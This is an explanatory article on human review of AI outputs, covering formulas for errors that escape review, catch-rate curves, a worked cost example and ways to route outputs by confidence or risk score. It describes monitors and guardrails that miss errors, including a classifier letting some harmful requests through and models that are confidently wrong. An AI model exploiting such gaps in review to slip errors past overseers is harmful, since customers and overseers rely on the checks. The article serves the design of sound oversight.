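# Human review of AI outputs: designing review policies, simulating them, and measuring the harm that still reaches customers

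## What human review does and how to calculate the harm that gets past it

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has written or decided before it takes effect. For example, a language model drafts an answer to a customer's complaint, an employee reads the draft, and the customer receives whatever the employee lets through. Lawyers check court filings that an AI helped to write, and doctors check AI-written notes of their consultations. Organisations commonly count this check as a safeguard because they assume the reviewer will notice the AI's mistakes.

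The assumption holds some of the time, and an organisation can estimate how often. Some wrong outputs are never checked, because nobody planned to check them or nobody had the time. Others are checked, but the reviewer misses the mistake. An organisation influences both through its review policy, which sets which AI outputs a person checks, when, for how long, and what happens if nobody gets to them. A policy of having someone glance at everything lets through very different mistakes from a policy of having a specialist spend five minutes on every refund above 200 euros.

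### When the person looks, and what the person can change

With review before release, a person must approve the output before the customer receives it. With monitoring, the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. With checking after release, someone examines output the customer already has, so the company can only correct, refund or apologise. Only review before release can keep a particular error from ever reaching the customer. Monitoring limits how far a fault spreads once someone notices it, and checking after release reduces how long it does damage.

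Holding an output back for review delays it. Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells estimates of AI risk, bases the choice of when to review an action on whether the company can undo it. A reversible action can go ahead and a person can check it afterwards, which avoids most of the delay, but an irreversible action has to wait for review. The post's example of the delay is a four-minute review in an automated workflow that would otherwise finish in nine seconds.

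People are usually described as "in the loop" when they take an active part in the system's operation, "on the loop" when they supervise and intervene only if necessary, and "out of the loop" when the system runs without them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies human involvement by what the person's answer can change. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the process continue or halt it. In "endpoint action", the machine does its part and then hands over to a person, whose answer becomes the result. In "involved interaction", the work passes back and forth many times. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or refuse uses trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes to choose from, the driver performs an endpoint action.

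These categories do not depend on when the review happens. An employee who reads every draft reply before it goes out but can only send or block it is doing trivial monitoring, while one who can rewrite the draft is not. Reviewers can block a bad reply if they recognise that it is wrong, but to correct it they must be able to do the task that the company gave to the AI. Chiodo and colleagues make a similar point about published design patterns for human involvement, which provide for correcting the machine's work but omit the option of abandoning it.

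### Errors that got out

In July 2025 the Tasmania Tours website published a blog post recommending the Weldborough Hot Springs, a "tranquil haven" in northeast Tasmania. Weldborough has no hot springs. The company's owner had outsourced its marketing to a third party that used AI. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) reports that the owner normally reviews each post, but that this one went out while he was abroad. By September tourists were phoning the local hotel, whose owner recalled about five calls a day and then people "turning up in droves". *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) adds that a group of 24 drivers made a detour there, and that the company's owner said some posts had become public "by mistake".

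The company's review policy was that the owner read everything, but it had no working plan for when the owner was away.

An error can also get out despite a review, as happened at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. According to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*, an emergency motion the firm filed in a New York bankruptcy court contained about 42 inaccuracies, including wrong citations and misquotations of the US Bankruptcy Code. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) dates the letter of apology to 18 April 2026. In it Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring group, wrote that staff had not followed the firm's AI policies, and conceded that its review process had failed to identify the false citations. Opposing counsel found them. The motion and the hot springs post,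 which went out unread, both contained escaped errors, meaning wrong outputs that reach the customer (here a court and a reader), whether a reviewer missed them or never saw them.

Single cases don't show how common this is, and a survey figure that circulated widely in September 2026 measures only what respondents believed. It comes from *GenAI for Financial Services: Velocity and Verification*, a report by Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams. The company's press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), states the finding more carefully in its body than in its headline. According to the body, 62% of respondents *believe* that an AI mistake reached a client *or a decision-maker inside the firm* in the previous year. Nobody compared the documents with the right answers, and a large part of the 62% chose a reply to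 the effect that an error had "probably" gone out uncaught, which means they had not observed one.

The size of that part is unclear. The press release gives the "probably" group as 46%, apparently of all respondents. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reads it as 46% of the 62%, which would be about 29% of everyone. The release also describes the survey as drawing on the company's 75,000 users but doesn't include the number who answered. Macabacus also had a product to sell, an AI tool for reviewing presentations that it launched the same day. In the launch announcement (Macabacus, 2026), the 62% who believed such an error had reached clients became "as many as 62%" of teams "reporting" that they had shipped one.

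The survey still shows that many respondents suspect errors escape, even though most of them check AI-generated work. According to Randall, 85% spend half an hour or more checking it before it goes to a client. But the 62% is the share of people who suspect at least one error in a year. It doesn't measure what share of documents was wrong or what share of those a reviewer stopped, and a company needs both numbers to work out what its own review achieves.

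### Counting the errors that escape

In an invented example, a company's AI drafts 10,000 customer replies a week, and 300 of them are wrong. The number of outputs, N, is 10,000. The error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong before any review, which here is 0.03. N × p gives the 300 wrong replies.

Some share of those 300 goes to reviewers. Call it g. Of the wrong replies that come before a reviewer, the reviewer stops or corrects a share d, the catch rate. Review therefore removes N × p × g × d errors. What remains consists of errors that no reviewer saw, N × p × (1 − g), and errors that a reviewer saw and missed, N × p × g × (1 − d). Added together:

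escaped errors = N × p × (1 − g × d)

If the company checks a random half of its replies and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors in those replies, then g is 0.5, d is 0.6 and 210 errors escape each week. Reviewers never saw 150 of these errors and approved the other 60.

The share g is the fraction of errors that go to a person for review, while coverage is the fraction of all outputs that do. The two are equal on average when the company selects outputs at random. A company can do better than chance by giving each output a risk score, a number from rules or a model that estimates how likely an error is or how much harm it would cause, and sending the outputs with high scores to a person. If the riskiest tenth of the replies contained half of the errors, coverage would be 0.1 and g would be 0.5. (Research on selective prediction, which studies when a model should decide alone and when it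 should defer, instead uses "coverage" for the share that the AI handles by itself.) To find g for a proposed rule before using it, the company can run a replay, which applies the rule to recorded cases with known answers, and calculate the share of errors that the rule would have sent to a person.

Because g and d enter the formula only as a product, a low value of either one limits what the other can achieve. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the United States food-assistance programme, has this structure. In its baseline, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect and human reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of the detectable errors get fixed. If either share falls to 60% while the other stays at 80%, the number of jurisdictions that reach the study's target through AI-directed review alone drops to 17.

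Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the number of undetected errors per period as Vp(1 − d), where V is the volume of outputs. This is the same formula with g included in d, since errors in unreviewed outputs count as undetected. Keeping g and d separate is more useful for designing a review policy, because a company raises g by changing which outputs people review and d by changing how they review them. Naito also points out that an institution sees only Vpd errors. A company that calculates the AI's error rate from its reviewers' corrections will therefore underestimate it, and the more errors the reviewers miss, the larger the underestimate will be.

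The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026), a study of 565 clinical notes written by three AI scribes (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's record of it), reports that the share of notes flagged as defective rises from 28% to 97% when only the standard of review changes. It advises buyers to ask for the measuring instrument along with the rate. The company with 10,000 replies therefore has to decide whether an accurate reply that omits a useful detail counts as one of the 300 errors. It also has to use the same definition for p and d, because multiplying an error rate that includes trivial slips by a catch rate measured only on serious mistakes gives a meaningless number.

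### From escaped errors to harm, and to the value of review

Counting escaped errors gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrongly refused refund. Suppose 30 of the 300 wrong replies cost 500 euros each and the other 270 cost 10 euros each. Without review, the costly errors cause 15,000 euros of harm a week and the cheap ones cause 2,700, for a total of 17,700 euros. A policy that stopped all the cheap errors and none of the costly ones would cut the number of errors by 90% but the harm by only about 15%.

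Residual harm is the total loss caused by escaped errors, each weighted by its severity. With several kinds of error, one works out the sum kind by kind:

residual harm = sum over kinds of error of (number of errors × loss per error × (1 − g × d))

where g and d may differ from one kind to the next. Only if they are the same for all kinds does the sum reduce to the harm without review multiplied by (1 − g × d).

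The loss per error should include the company's losses as well as the customer's. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts the best-known precedent, in which an Air Canada chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a full-fare ticket. The airline had no such policy. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to pay.

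Review has costs of its own. The company pays the reviewers. Customers wait while their replies sit in a queue. And reviewers sometimes commit a false rejection: they block a correct output, or change it for the worse. So:

net value of review = (harm without review − residual harm) − reviewer pay − cost of delay − cost of false rejections

Kovrr sets out the same terms and observes that the common break-even test uses only two of them. Under that test, review is worthwhile if it costs less than the error rate multiplied by the loss from an uncaught error. This assumes a catch rate of 1, meaning that reviewers catch every error. An error that a reviewer approves does as much damage as it would have without review, and the company has also paid for the review.

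The same reasoning applies to a single output. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers one field that software has read from a financial document, say an invoice total. The field is correct with probability q, an error in it costs L, a review costs c, and after review the field is still wrong with probability r_H. Accepting the field straight away has an expected loss of (1 − q) × L. Reviewing it has an expected loss of c + r_H × L. Review is therefore the better choice exactly when

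q < 1 − r_H − c/L

Suppose a review costs 1 euro and leaves 1% of the reviewed fields wrong. If an error costs 10 euros, review saves money only when the software is less than 89% likely to be right. If an error costs 500 euros, review saves money when the software is less than 98.8% likely to be right. Many systems use a single confidence threshold to decide which outputs to send to a person, but that threshold will be wrong for at least one of these cases.

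The rule has a weak point in r_H, which it treats as a fixed number. When reviewers introduce no errors of their own, the chance that an error survives review is the chance that there was one, 1 − q, times the chance of missing it, 1 − d. Putting that in place of r_H turns the condition into

c < (1 − q) × d × L

A review should cost less than the probability of an error times the catch rate times the loss the error would cause. Kovrr's rule for deciding which items to review is nearly the same, but it omits the probability of an error, which Kovrr includes in its formula for the total value of review. If 3% of replies are wrong, this omission makes review look 33 times as valuable as it is.

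The break-even error rate depends on the catch rate. In an experiment from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial statements that another AI had drafted. Under the instructions, looking up one line counted as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so checking every draft saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contained an error. This assumes that a full check finds every error. If the reviewer caught only half, the break-even rate would be 9%.

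### Time per item and the catch curve

So far we have taken the catch rate as given, but in practice it depends on how long the reviewer looks. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that supports this. When examiners get a promotion that reduces their allotted hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are on average less likely to be valid.

A simple way to put the dependence into a calculation is the catch curve

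d(r) = dmax × (1 − exp(−k × r))

where r is the number of minutes a reviewer spends on an item, dmax is the highest catch rate that any amount of time could achieve, and k sets how quickly the reviewer gets there. The form follows from one assumption. Take an error that the reviewer is able to recognise, and suppose that every further moment of reading brings the same chance of noticing it, however long the reviewer has already read. Then the share of such errors still unnoticed shrinks by a constant proportion each minute, and after r minutes it is exp(−k × r). With k at 0.6 per minute, 55% are unnoticed after one minute, 30% after two and 17% after three.

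The factor dmax accounts for errors that more reading would not reveal. If a reply quotes last year's refund deadline and the reviewer's handbook does too, the reviewer will not catch the error even after studying the reply for an hour. Automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs, can make a reviewer catch fewer errors in the same time per item, so the same person may have a lower detection curve for the AI's drafts than for a colleague's.

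With dmax at 0.9 and k at 0.6, the catch rate is 0.41 after one minute of review. The second minute adds 0.22 and the third adds 0.12. After five minutes the rate is 0.86, and more time adds little.

Engineers have long used curves of this kind to describe people who search for things, such as inspectors looking for flaws in manufactured goods. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) notes that research on search typically assumes the exponential form, and sets out to establish when that assumption is valid. The constant chance of noticing describes someone whose attention wanders over the item and may return to places already examined. But a reviewer who works through a reply line by line and never looks twice finds errors at an even rate until the end, so the curve rises in a straight line to a ceiling. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*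 calculates the best inspection speed for this kind of orderly search. The same researchers had earlier done so for random search.

*Counting the Bandages* provides some evidence that checking documents has diminishing returns, though its reviewer was an AI. The reviewer had to find seeded errors, which are mistakes the experimenter deliberately placed in the drafts. When it could look up only one line, it caught about a third of them, and it chose the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would have. It evidently looked first where an error was most likely, so later lookups had less to find. People who know their subject may well do the same, but the experiment did not test people. The values 0.9 and 0.6 in the example are invented. A real company would have to estimate its own, most directly by giving its reviewers drafts with seeded errors and varying the time they have.

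### The example worked through

The invented company employs four reviewers, each with 30 hours a week for checking. Reviewer capacity is the reviewer time available in a period at the depth of checking the task needs, and the company has at most 7,200 minutes a week. Naito expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the volume of outputs, L is the minutes each one needs, and C is capacity. If a proper check of a reply takes three minutes, the company needs 30,000 minutes a week and has less than a quarter of that. It must leave some replies unchecked or check each one less well than it should.

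Suppose the company checks every reply. Each reply then gets 0.72 minutes, or 43 seconds, and the catch curve gives a catch rate of 0.32 at that speed. Since every reply goes to a reviewer, g is 1, and review stops about 95 of the 300 errors. The remaining 205 reach customers, including about 20 of the costly ones. The residual harm is about 12,100 euros a week, so two thirds of the harm still gets through even though a person checks every reply.

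The company's review log would understate the AI's error rate. It would show 95 corrections in 10,000 replies, or just under 1%, when the true error rate is 3%. If the company then halved the reviewers' time, the log would show about 52 corrections, as though the AI had improved.

Whether the review is worth its cost depends on what the reviewers are paid. At 30 euros for an hour of checking, the four reviewers cost 3,600 euros a week and prevent about 5,600 euros of harm, which leaves about 2,000 euros before counting the costs of delay and false rejections. The break-even test that omits the catch rate would have given a gain of 14,100 euros. If a spoiled reply costs 10 euros, as much as one of the cheap errors, about 200 false rejections a week would use up the 2,000 euros. That is only 2% of the 9,700 replies that were correct to begin with.

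More staff would help a little. Each extra minute of checking prevents less harm than the one before, as the catch curve shows, so adding time is worthwhile only while the value of the harm prevented exceeds the added wages. With these numbers, that limit is about 65 seconds per reply, which would take six reviewers instead of four and raise the weekly net value by about 200 euros. More than half of the harm would still get through, but spending longer on every reply would cost more than it saved.

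The company could also keep its four reviewers and have them read fewer replies more carefully. Suppose it picks the replies at random:

| Minutes per reply | Replies checked per week | Catch rate | Errors stopped | Residual harm (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 95 | 12,100 |
| 1 | 7,200 | 0.41 | 88 | 12,500 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 0.63 | 68 | 13,700 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 0.75 | 54 | 14,500 |
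| 5 | 1,440 | 0.86 | 37 | 15,500 |

When total review time is fixed, checking fewer replies more carefully stops fewer errors, because the first seconds spent on an unread reply stop more errors than the last seconds spent on one that a reviewer has nearly finished. This result also partly depends on the simple curve used here, which assumes that a reviewer begins to find errors at once. If the reviewer first needs half a minute to read the customer's message, 43 seconds a reply leaves 13 for checking, and reading every reply stops only 33 errors. The best random policy is then to spend about 100 seconds on each of 43% of the replies, which stops 59 errors.

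Kovrr argues that giving reviewers fewer items and more time for each raises the catch rate on those items and so increases the return on review. The catch rates in the table do rise with more time, but every error in an unread reply escapes, and with random selection these missed errors outnumber the extra ones caught. Reviewing fewer replies therefore helps only if reviewers receive a larger share of the errors than of the replies. At three minutes each, they can read 24% of the replies, which would have to contain more than 42% of the errors for reviewers to catch more than they do by spending 43 seconds on every reply.

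## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

At the invented company, spending three minutes on each of 2,400 replies works better than a quick look at all 10,000 only if those 2,400 contain well over 24% of the errors. The company therefore needs to predict which replies are likely to be wrong, or would be expensive if wrong, before anyone reads them.

### Reviewing everything, or a random share

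Reviewing everything needs no such forecast, so no error escapes because of a wrong one, and the company can start on the first day without any data. At low volumes, few policies do better. If the AI wrote 2,400 replies a week, for example, the four reviewers could spend three minutes on each. If volume grows but staff numbers do not, reviewers have less time for each reply and catch a smaller share of the errors. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator on AI systems that take actions, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all these systems' work "becomes impractical at scale".

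With a random sample, reviewers can still spend three minutes on each reply they check, but most replies go unreviewed. In the example, this prevents about 3,200 euros of harm a week. After paying the reviewers, the company would lose about 400 euros a week, even before counting delay and false rejections.

Organisations often review a fixed percentage of outputs. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes a hypothetical insurer whose weekly decisions rise from 1,000 to 5,000 once AI helps to make them, while the share that people review falls from 10% to 5%. Reviewers then read 250 decisions instead of 100, but the number of unreviewed decisions grows from 900 to 4,750.

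The percentage also leaves out most of what determines how many errors reviewers stop. Suppose the company with 10,000 replies reviews 10% of them. If reviewers spend half a minute on each of 1,000 random replies, they stop 7 of the 300 errors. With three minutes each, they stop about 22. If the company also uses a good selection rule that puts half of all errors among the 1,000, they stop about 112. An audit report could describe all three policies as "10% human review". Whether any of them is enough depends on how much harm the errors do. For example, 280 wrong answers about opening hours do less damage than 280 wrongly refused claims.

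An Insurance Thought Leadership article suggests sorting decisions into those the AI may make alone, those a named person must own with the AI's help, and those that stay with people, before planning any audits. There is no official percentage of outputs to audit. According to the same article, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, still treats the right frequency of monitoring as an open question.

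### Fixed rules by stakes and reversibility

A stakes rule sends every output of a certain kind to a person. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim give the example of a customer-service chatbot, which may need only periodic checks when it tells customers where to find a form but human review each time it approves a reimbursement. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as payments and deletions, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. In one of its case studies, Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lapses at the end of the session.

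Such rules need no past data, and they apply however confident the AI is. In the example, they also select nearly the same replies as a cost calculation would. Three minutes of review cost 1.50 euros and catch 75% of errors, so by the condition c < (1 − q) × d × L, a review pays for itself when the probability of an error times its cost exceeds 2 euros. The probability has to exceed 0.4% if an error would cost 500 euros, and 20% if it would cost 10 euros. With an average error rate of 3%, it is therefore worth reviewing nearly every high-stakes reply and hardly any low-stakes ones, even when nobody can predict which replies are wrong.

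The class is hard to define. IMDA lists "sending communications" among its irreversible actions, which for this company would include all 10,000 replies and again leave reviewers only 43 seconds for each. A narrower rule, such as reviewing every reply to a customer who asks about a refund, would miss a reply about opening hours in which the AI also promises a refund. The company should apply the rule to what the AI wrote as well as to what the customer asked. If the class still contains more replies than the reviewers can read, the rule provides no way to choose among them.

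### A threshold on the AI's confidence

Among replies with the same stakes, reviewers should read the ones most likely to be wrong. The easiest way to estimate this is to have the model rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Replies rated below a threshold go to a person, and the rest go straight to the customer.

A risk-coverage curve shows what each possible threshold would let through. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines its two quantities for a threshold τ:

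coverage(τ) = outputs with confidence of at least τ / all outputs

risk(τ) = wrong outputs with confidence of at least τ / outputs with confidence of at least τ

Coverage here is the share that the AI handles alone, and "unread share" is a clearer name for it.

To draw the curve, the company takes recorded replies with known answers and sorts them from the highest confidence to the lowest. Working down the list, it calculates the error rate among the replies so far at each point. At the far right of the graph, where the unread share is 100%, this equals the AI's overall error rate. If confidence is informative, the curve lies well below that level further to the left. Otherwise, the curve is roughly flat, and the threshold does no better than choosing replies at random.

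A company that tolerates a 1% error rate among unread replies finds the largest unread share at which the curve is at or below 1%, and uses the confidence at that point as its threshold. A company whose reviewers only have time for 24% of replies reads the error rate off the curve at an unread share of 76%.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports both measures for a small model, Qwen-7B, on a set of science questions. The first confidence score was the average probability of the words in an answer. With 80% of the answers left unread, 36.9% of those unread answers were wrong. Keeping that error rate to 10% meant leaving only 0.9% of the answers unread. When the score instead came from the model checking its own answer in a second step, the error rate with 80% unread fell to 27.1%, and the share left unread at a 10% error rate rose to 46.3%. The self-check helped much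 less on questions about common falsehoods.

A curve is reliable only if it is based on enough cases. If 100 replies above a threshold contain no errors, a true error rate of 3% is still plausible, which is why the method in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* adds a statistical guarantee for small samples. The cases must also resemble future cases. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which raw confidence became unreliable once the kind of question changed. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that a single threshold accepts English requests more often than requests in other languages, so a company with customers in several languages needs a separate curve for each language.

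The threshold has to come from the curve because a model's stated probability of success can be far from its actual success rate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only 9 of them, or 10%. Its ranking was still useful. In a random pair of one resolved and one unresolved problem, the chance that the model had rated the resolved one higher is about 71%. Conversely, *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) points out that a model's probabilities can be accurate on average simply because it is uncertain about everything, which doesn't help anyone choose what to review.

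Models differ a good deal in how closely their stated probabilities match outcomes. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, since superseded, on 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five scored worse than the 0.1875 that anyone can get by guessing at random and stating 25% each time.

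Stated confidence also clusters on a few values. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), two methods of training a model to state its confidence gave 15 and 22 usable thresholds on mathematics problems, compared with 372 for a score read from the model's internal state. With one of these training methods, half the answers to coding problems shared the highest value, so no threshold could separate them.

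### Errors the AI makes confidently

Confidence routing sends the AI's high-confidence errors straight to the customer. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 21 of them were wrong. A rule that sends answers with a confidence below 90 to a reviewer would have sent none of those errors. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the same rule would have sent 26 of the 123 answers (21%), including 8 of the 13 errors (62%). The counts are small, and Sánchez found that the automatic grading had rejected some correct answers because of how they were written.

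Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how this affects routing, using three small open models and about 6,100 questions on company filings. Wang called an answer confident if the model reached it again in all eight further attempts, and 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong. One routing policy asked the model whether its own answer was true and sent the 20% of answers with the lowest scores to review. Those answers contained 32% to 37% of all errors, compared with the 20% expected from a random choice. But they contained only 23% and 22% of the confidently wrong answers for two of the models, which is hardly better than chance, and 7% for the third, where a random choice would have found almost three times as many.

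*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a narrow task on which three of six models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Sending their low-confidence answers to a person would have filled the review queue with correct ones. This may be partly because the model is judging its own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than as the user's.

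### A risk score from a second model

A separate model can score each reply without relying on the first model's stated confidence. Wang trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity inside the language model as it wrote. For one model, the 20% of answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious contained 45% of all errors and 40% of the confidently wrong ones. When the model judged itself, those figures were 37% and 23%. But a company can use a probe only if it runs the language model itself, and it must train a new one for each task. When Wang moved a probe from one set of financial questions to another, it usually did worse than the model's own confidence.

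A score also allows two thresholds instead of one, with further review only for cases that fall between them. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) filtered requests to a chatbot using Jev, a model that returns a probability for a judgment the developer specifies. When Jev blocked every request that scored 0.5 or more, the chatbot still answered 2.4% of the harmful requests, and 10.8% of the harmless ones went unanswered. With two thresholds, Jev blocked requests at 0.9 or above, passed those below 0.3, and checked the chatbot's answers to the rest, which made up 8.1% of requests. Refusals of harmless requests fell to 4.0%, but answers to harmful ones rose to 5.6%. Jev did the further check in this study, but a company could have a person do it. Tuning the thresholds improved the results on the requests used for tuning, but the advantage over a single threshold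 did not hold consistently on requests kept aside, so a company should test its thresholds on cases it did not use to choose them.

It should also test them on real errors. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report that Jev flagged 91% to 95% of the errors they had inserted into AI agents' work. Errors that agents make on their own may be harder to spot.

A high probability of error isn't the only reason to read a reply. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

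review value = probability of error × ease of correction × severity / cost of review

The test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, and reviewers could check 144. Ranking by probability of error alone filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of them. Ranking by review value raised that number to about 102. However, it also increased the severity-weighted total of unreviewed errors, and it sent reviewers none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding.

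Park and colleagues count only corrections as successes. But a reviewer who can hold back a wrong reply prevents the harm even without knowing the right answer, so the catch rate d is a better factor than ease of correction. When review time is limited, the company should rank replies by the harm a review is expected to prevent per minute, (1 − q) × d × L / minutes.

Evidence from breast screening suggests that routing by a risk score can work in practice. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Radiologists still read every mammogram, with one reader for scores up to 9 and two for a score of 10. Under standard practice, two radiologists read every one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women while the reading workload fell by 44%. These gains can't be attributed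 to routing alone, because the AI also supported the radiologists as they read, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* calculated what would happen if radiologists skipped the mammograms that the AI scored from 1 to 5. These made up 54% of the examinations and included only 1.6% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but they also included 24.3% of the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Improving the AI did not close this gap. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% with the version from the Swedish trial to 93.5% with a newer one, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%.

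Some interval cancers were probably not yet visible at screening, so no score could have flagged them. Even so, the same pattern could arise at a company that builds or tests its risk score on its reviewers' past corrections, because those records contain only the errors that reviewers noticed. A score can perform very well on those records and still be poor at finding the errors that reviewers tend to miss.

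### Learning to defer

A risk score estimates how likely the AI is to be wrong. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the ideal rule for a case x:

send x to the person if P(person right | x) ≥ P(AI right | x)

One rule gives each case to the AI or the person, whichever is more likely to be right. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the person has a 50% chance, the AI keeps the case despite its low confidence, but if the AI has a 95% chance and the person has a 99% chance, the person gets it. Research on classifiers that may decline to answer goes back to Chow in 1957. Madras and colleagues (2018) added a model of the person who takes over, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) found a training objective whose best solution is this rule.

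The rule describes a person who answers in place of the AI, whereas the company's reviewers start from the AI's draft. Let f be the share of correct replies that a reviewer spoils, and suppose the reviewer corrects every error caught. A reply that was right with probability q is then right after review with probability q × (1 − f) + (1 − q) × d. This is higher than q exactly when

(1 − q) × d > q × f

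In the example, where q is 0.97 and d is 0.75, reviewing an average reply makes it more likely to be right only if reviewers spoil fewer than 2.3% of correct replies. The limit rises to 6.1% for replies with an error rate of 7.5%, so good routing also makes the policy less sensitive to false rejections.

Learning to defer needs more data than a confidence threshold does. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes records of past cases with both the correct answer and the human experts' answers, which few companies keep. Most methods also treat the person's accuracy as fixed, but Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' own system bases each decision partly on the expert's recent record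 and outperformed standard learning to defer in tests with simulated experts.

That record shows whether the person was right only for the cases the system sends them. If the system stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it gets no evidence that the reviewer has recovered. The basic rule also treats all errors as equally bad and ignores how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) examines the workload problem for overloaded experts.

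### Three policies for the same four reviewers

Suppose the company builds a risk score, and the 2,400 replies with the highest scores contain 60% of all errors and 80% of the serious ones. Reviewers then see 180 errors, including 24 of the 30 serious ones that cost 500 euros each. At a catch rate of 0.75, they stop 135 errors, including 18 serious ones. The 12 serious errors and 153 cheap ones that escape cause about 7,500 euros of harm.

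| Policy | Errors stopped | Residual harm (euros) | Net value after reviewer pay (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at all 10,000 | 95 | 12,100 | 2,000 |
| Careful review of 2,400 at random | 54 | 14,500 | −400 |
| Careful review of the 2,400 riskiest | 135 | 7,500 | 6,600 |

The result depends heavily on how good the score is. Wang's probe reached 45% of the errors for one model at a slightly smaller budget. If the 2,400 replies contained only that share of each kind of error, the residual harm would be about 11,700 euros, barely better than with the quick look. The company might also do without a score. A stakes rule that selected 2,400 replies would leave the same 7,500 euros of harm if it covered about 86% of the serious errors and no more than a random share of the cheap ones.

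A slow start reduces the value of the quick look most. Suppose reviewers spend the first minute opening the customer's record and catch no errors in that time. The quick look, at 43 seconds a reply, then stops no errors, though the company still pays for the reviewers' time. Careful reviewers still have two useful minutes, which give a catch rate of 0.63. The random policy stops about 45 errors but loses about 900 euros a week. The routed policy stops about 113 and leaves about 9,200 euros of harm, for a net value of 4,900 euros. Before choosing between a quick look and a careful one, the company should therefore time how long its reviewers take to begin judging a reply.

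### A small random sample under every policy

The routed policy leaves 7,600 replies unread, with 120 errors among them. The example assumes these figures, but a real company could not learn them from its review log, which covers only the replies that the score selected. If the AI began to make a new kind of mistake in replies with low scores, those mistakes would reach customers without appearing in the log.

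The company can guard against this by also having reviewers carefully read a few randomly chosen replies. These can reveal serious errors outside the class selected by a stakes rule, or errors missed during a quick look at everything. Two papers on evaluating AI systems support choosing some cases at random. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) found that randomised audits added useful information when the existing records came from selective routing. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found little benefit in picking cases by how close an AI judge's scores were, and recommends uniform random sampling because it is simple and unbiased.

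In the example, sampling unread replies lets few extra errors through. If the company replaces the 100 lowest-scoring of its 2,400 routed reviews with a sample of 100 unread replies, it misses at most about six errors a week that it would have stopped, and catches one or two others. Over a year the samples will contain about 80 errors, enough to notice a common fault that the score misses. Sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. Only six of the 7,600 unread replies each week contain a serious error, so the sample would include one about every 13 weeks.

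## How many errors reviewers catch

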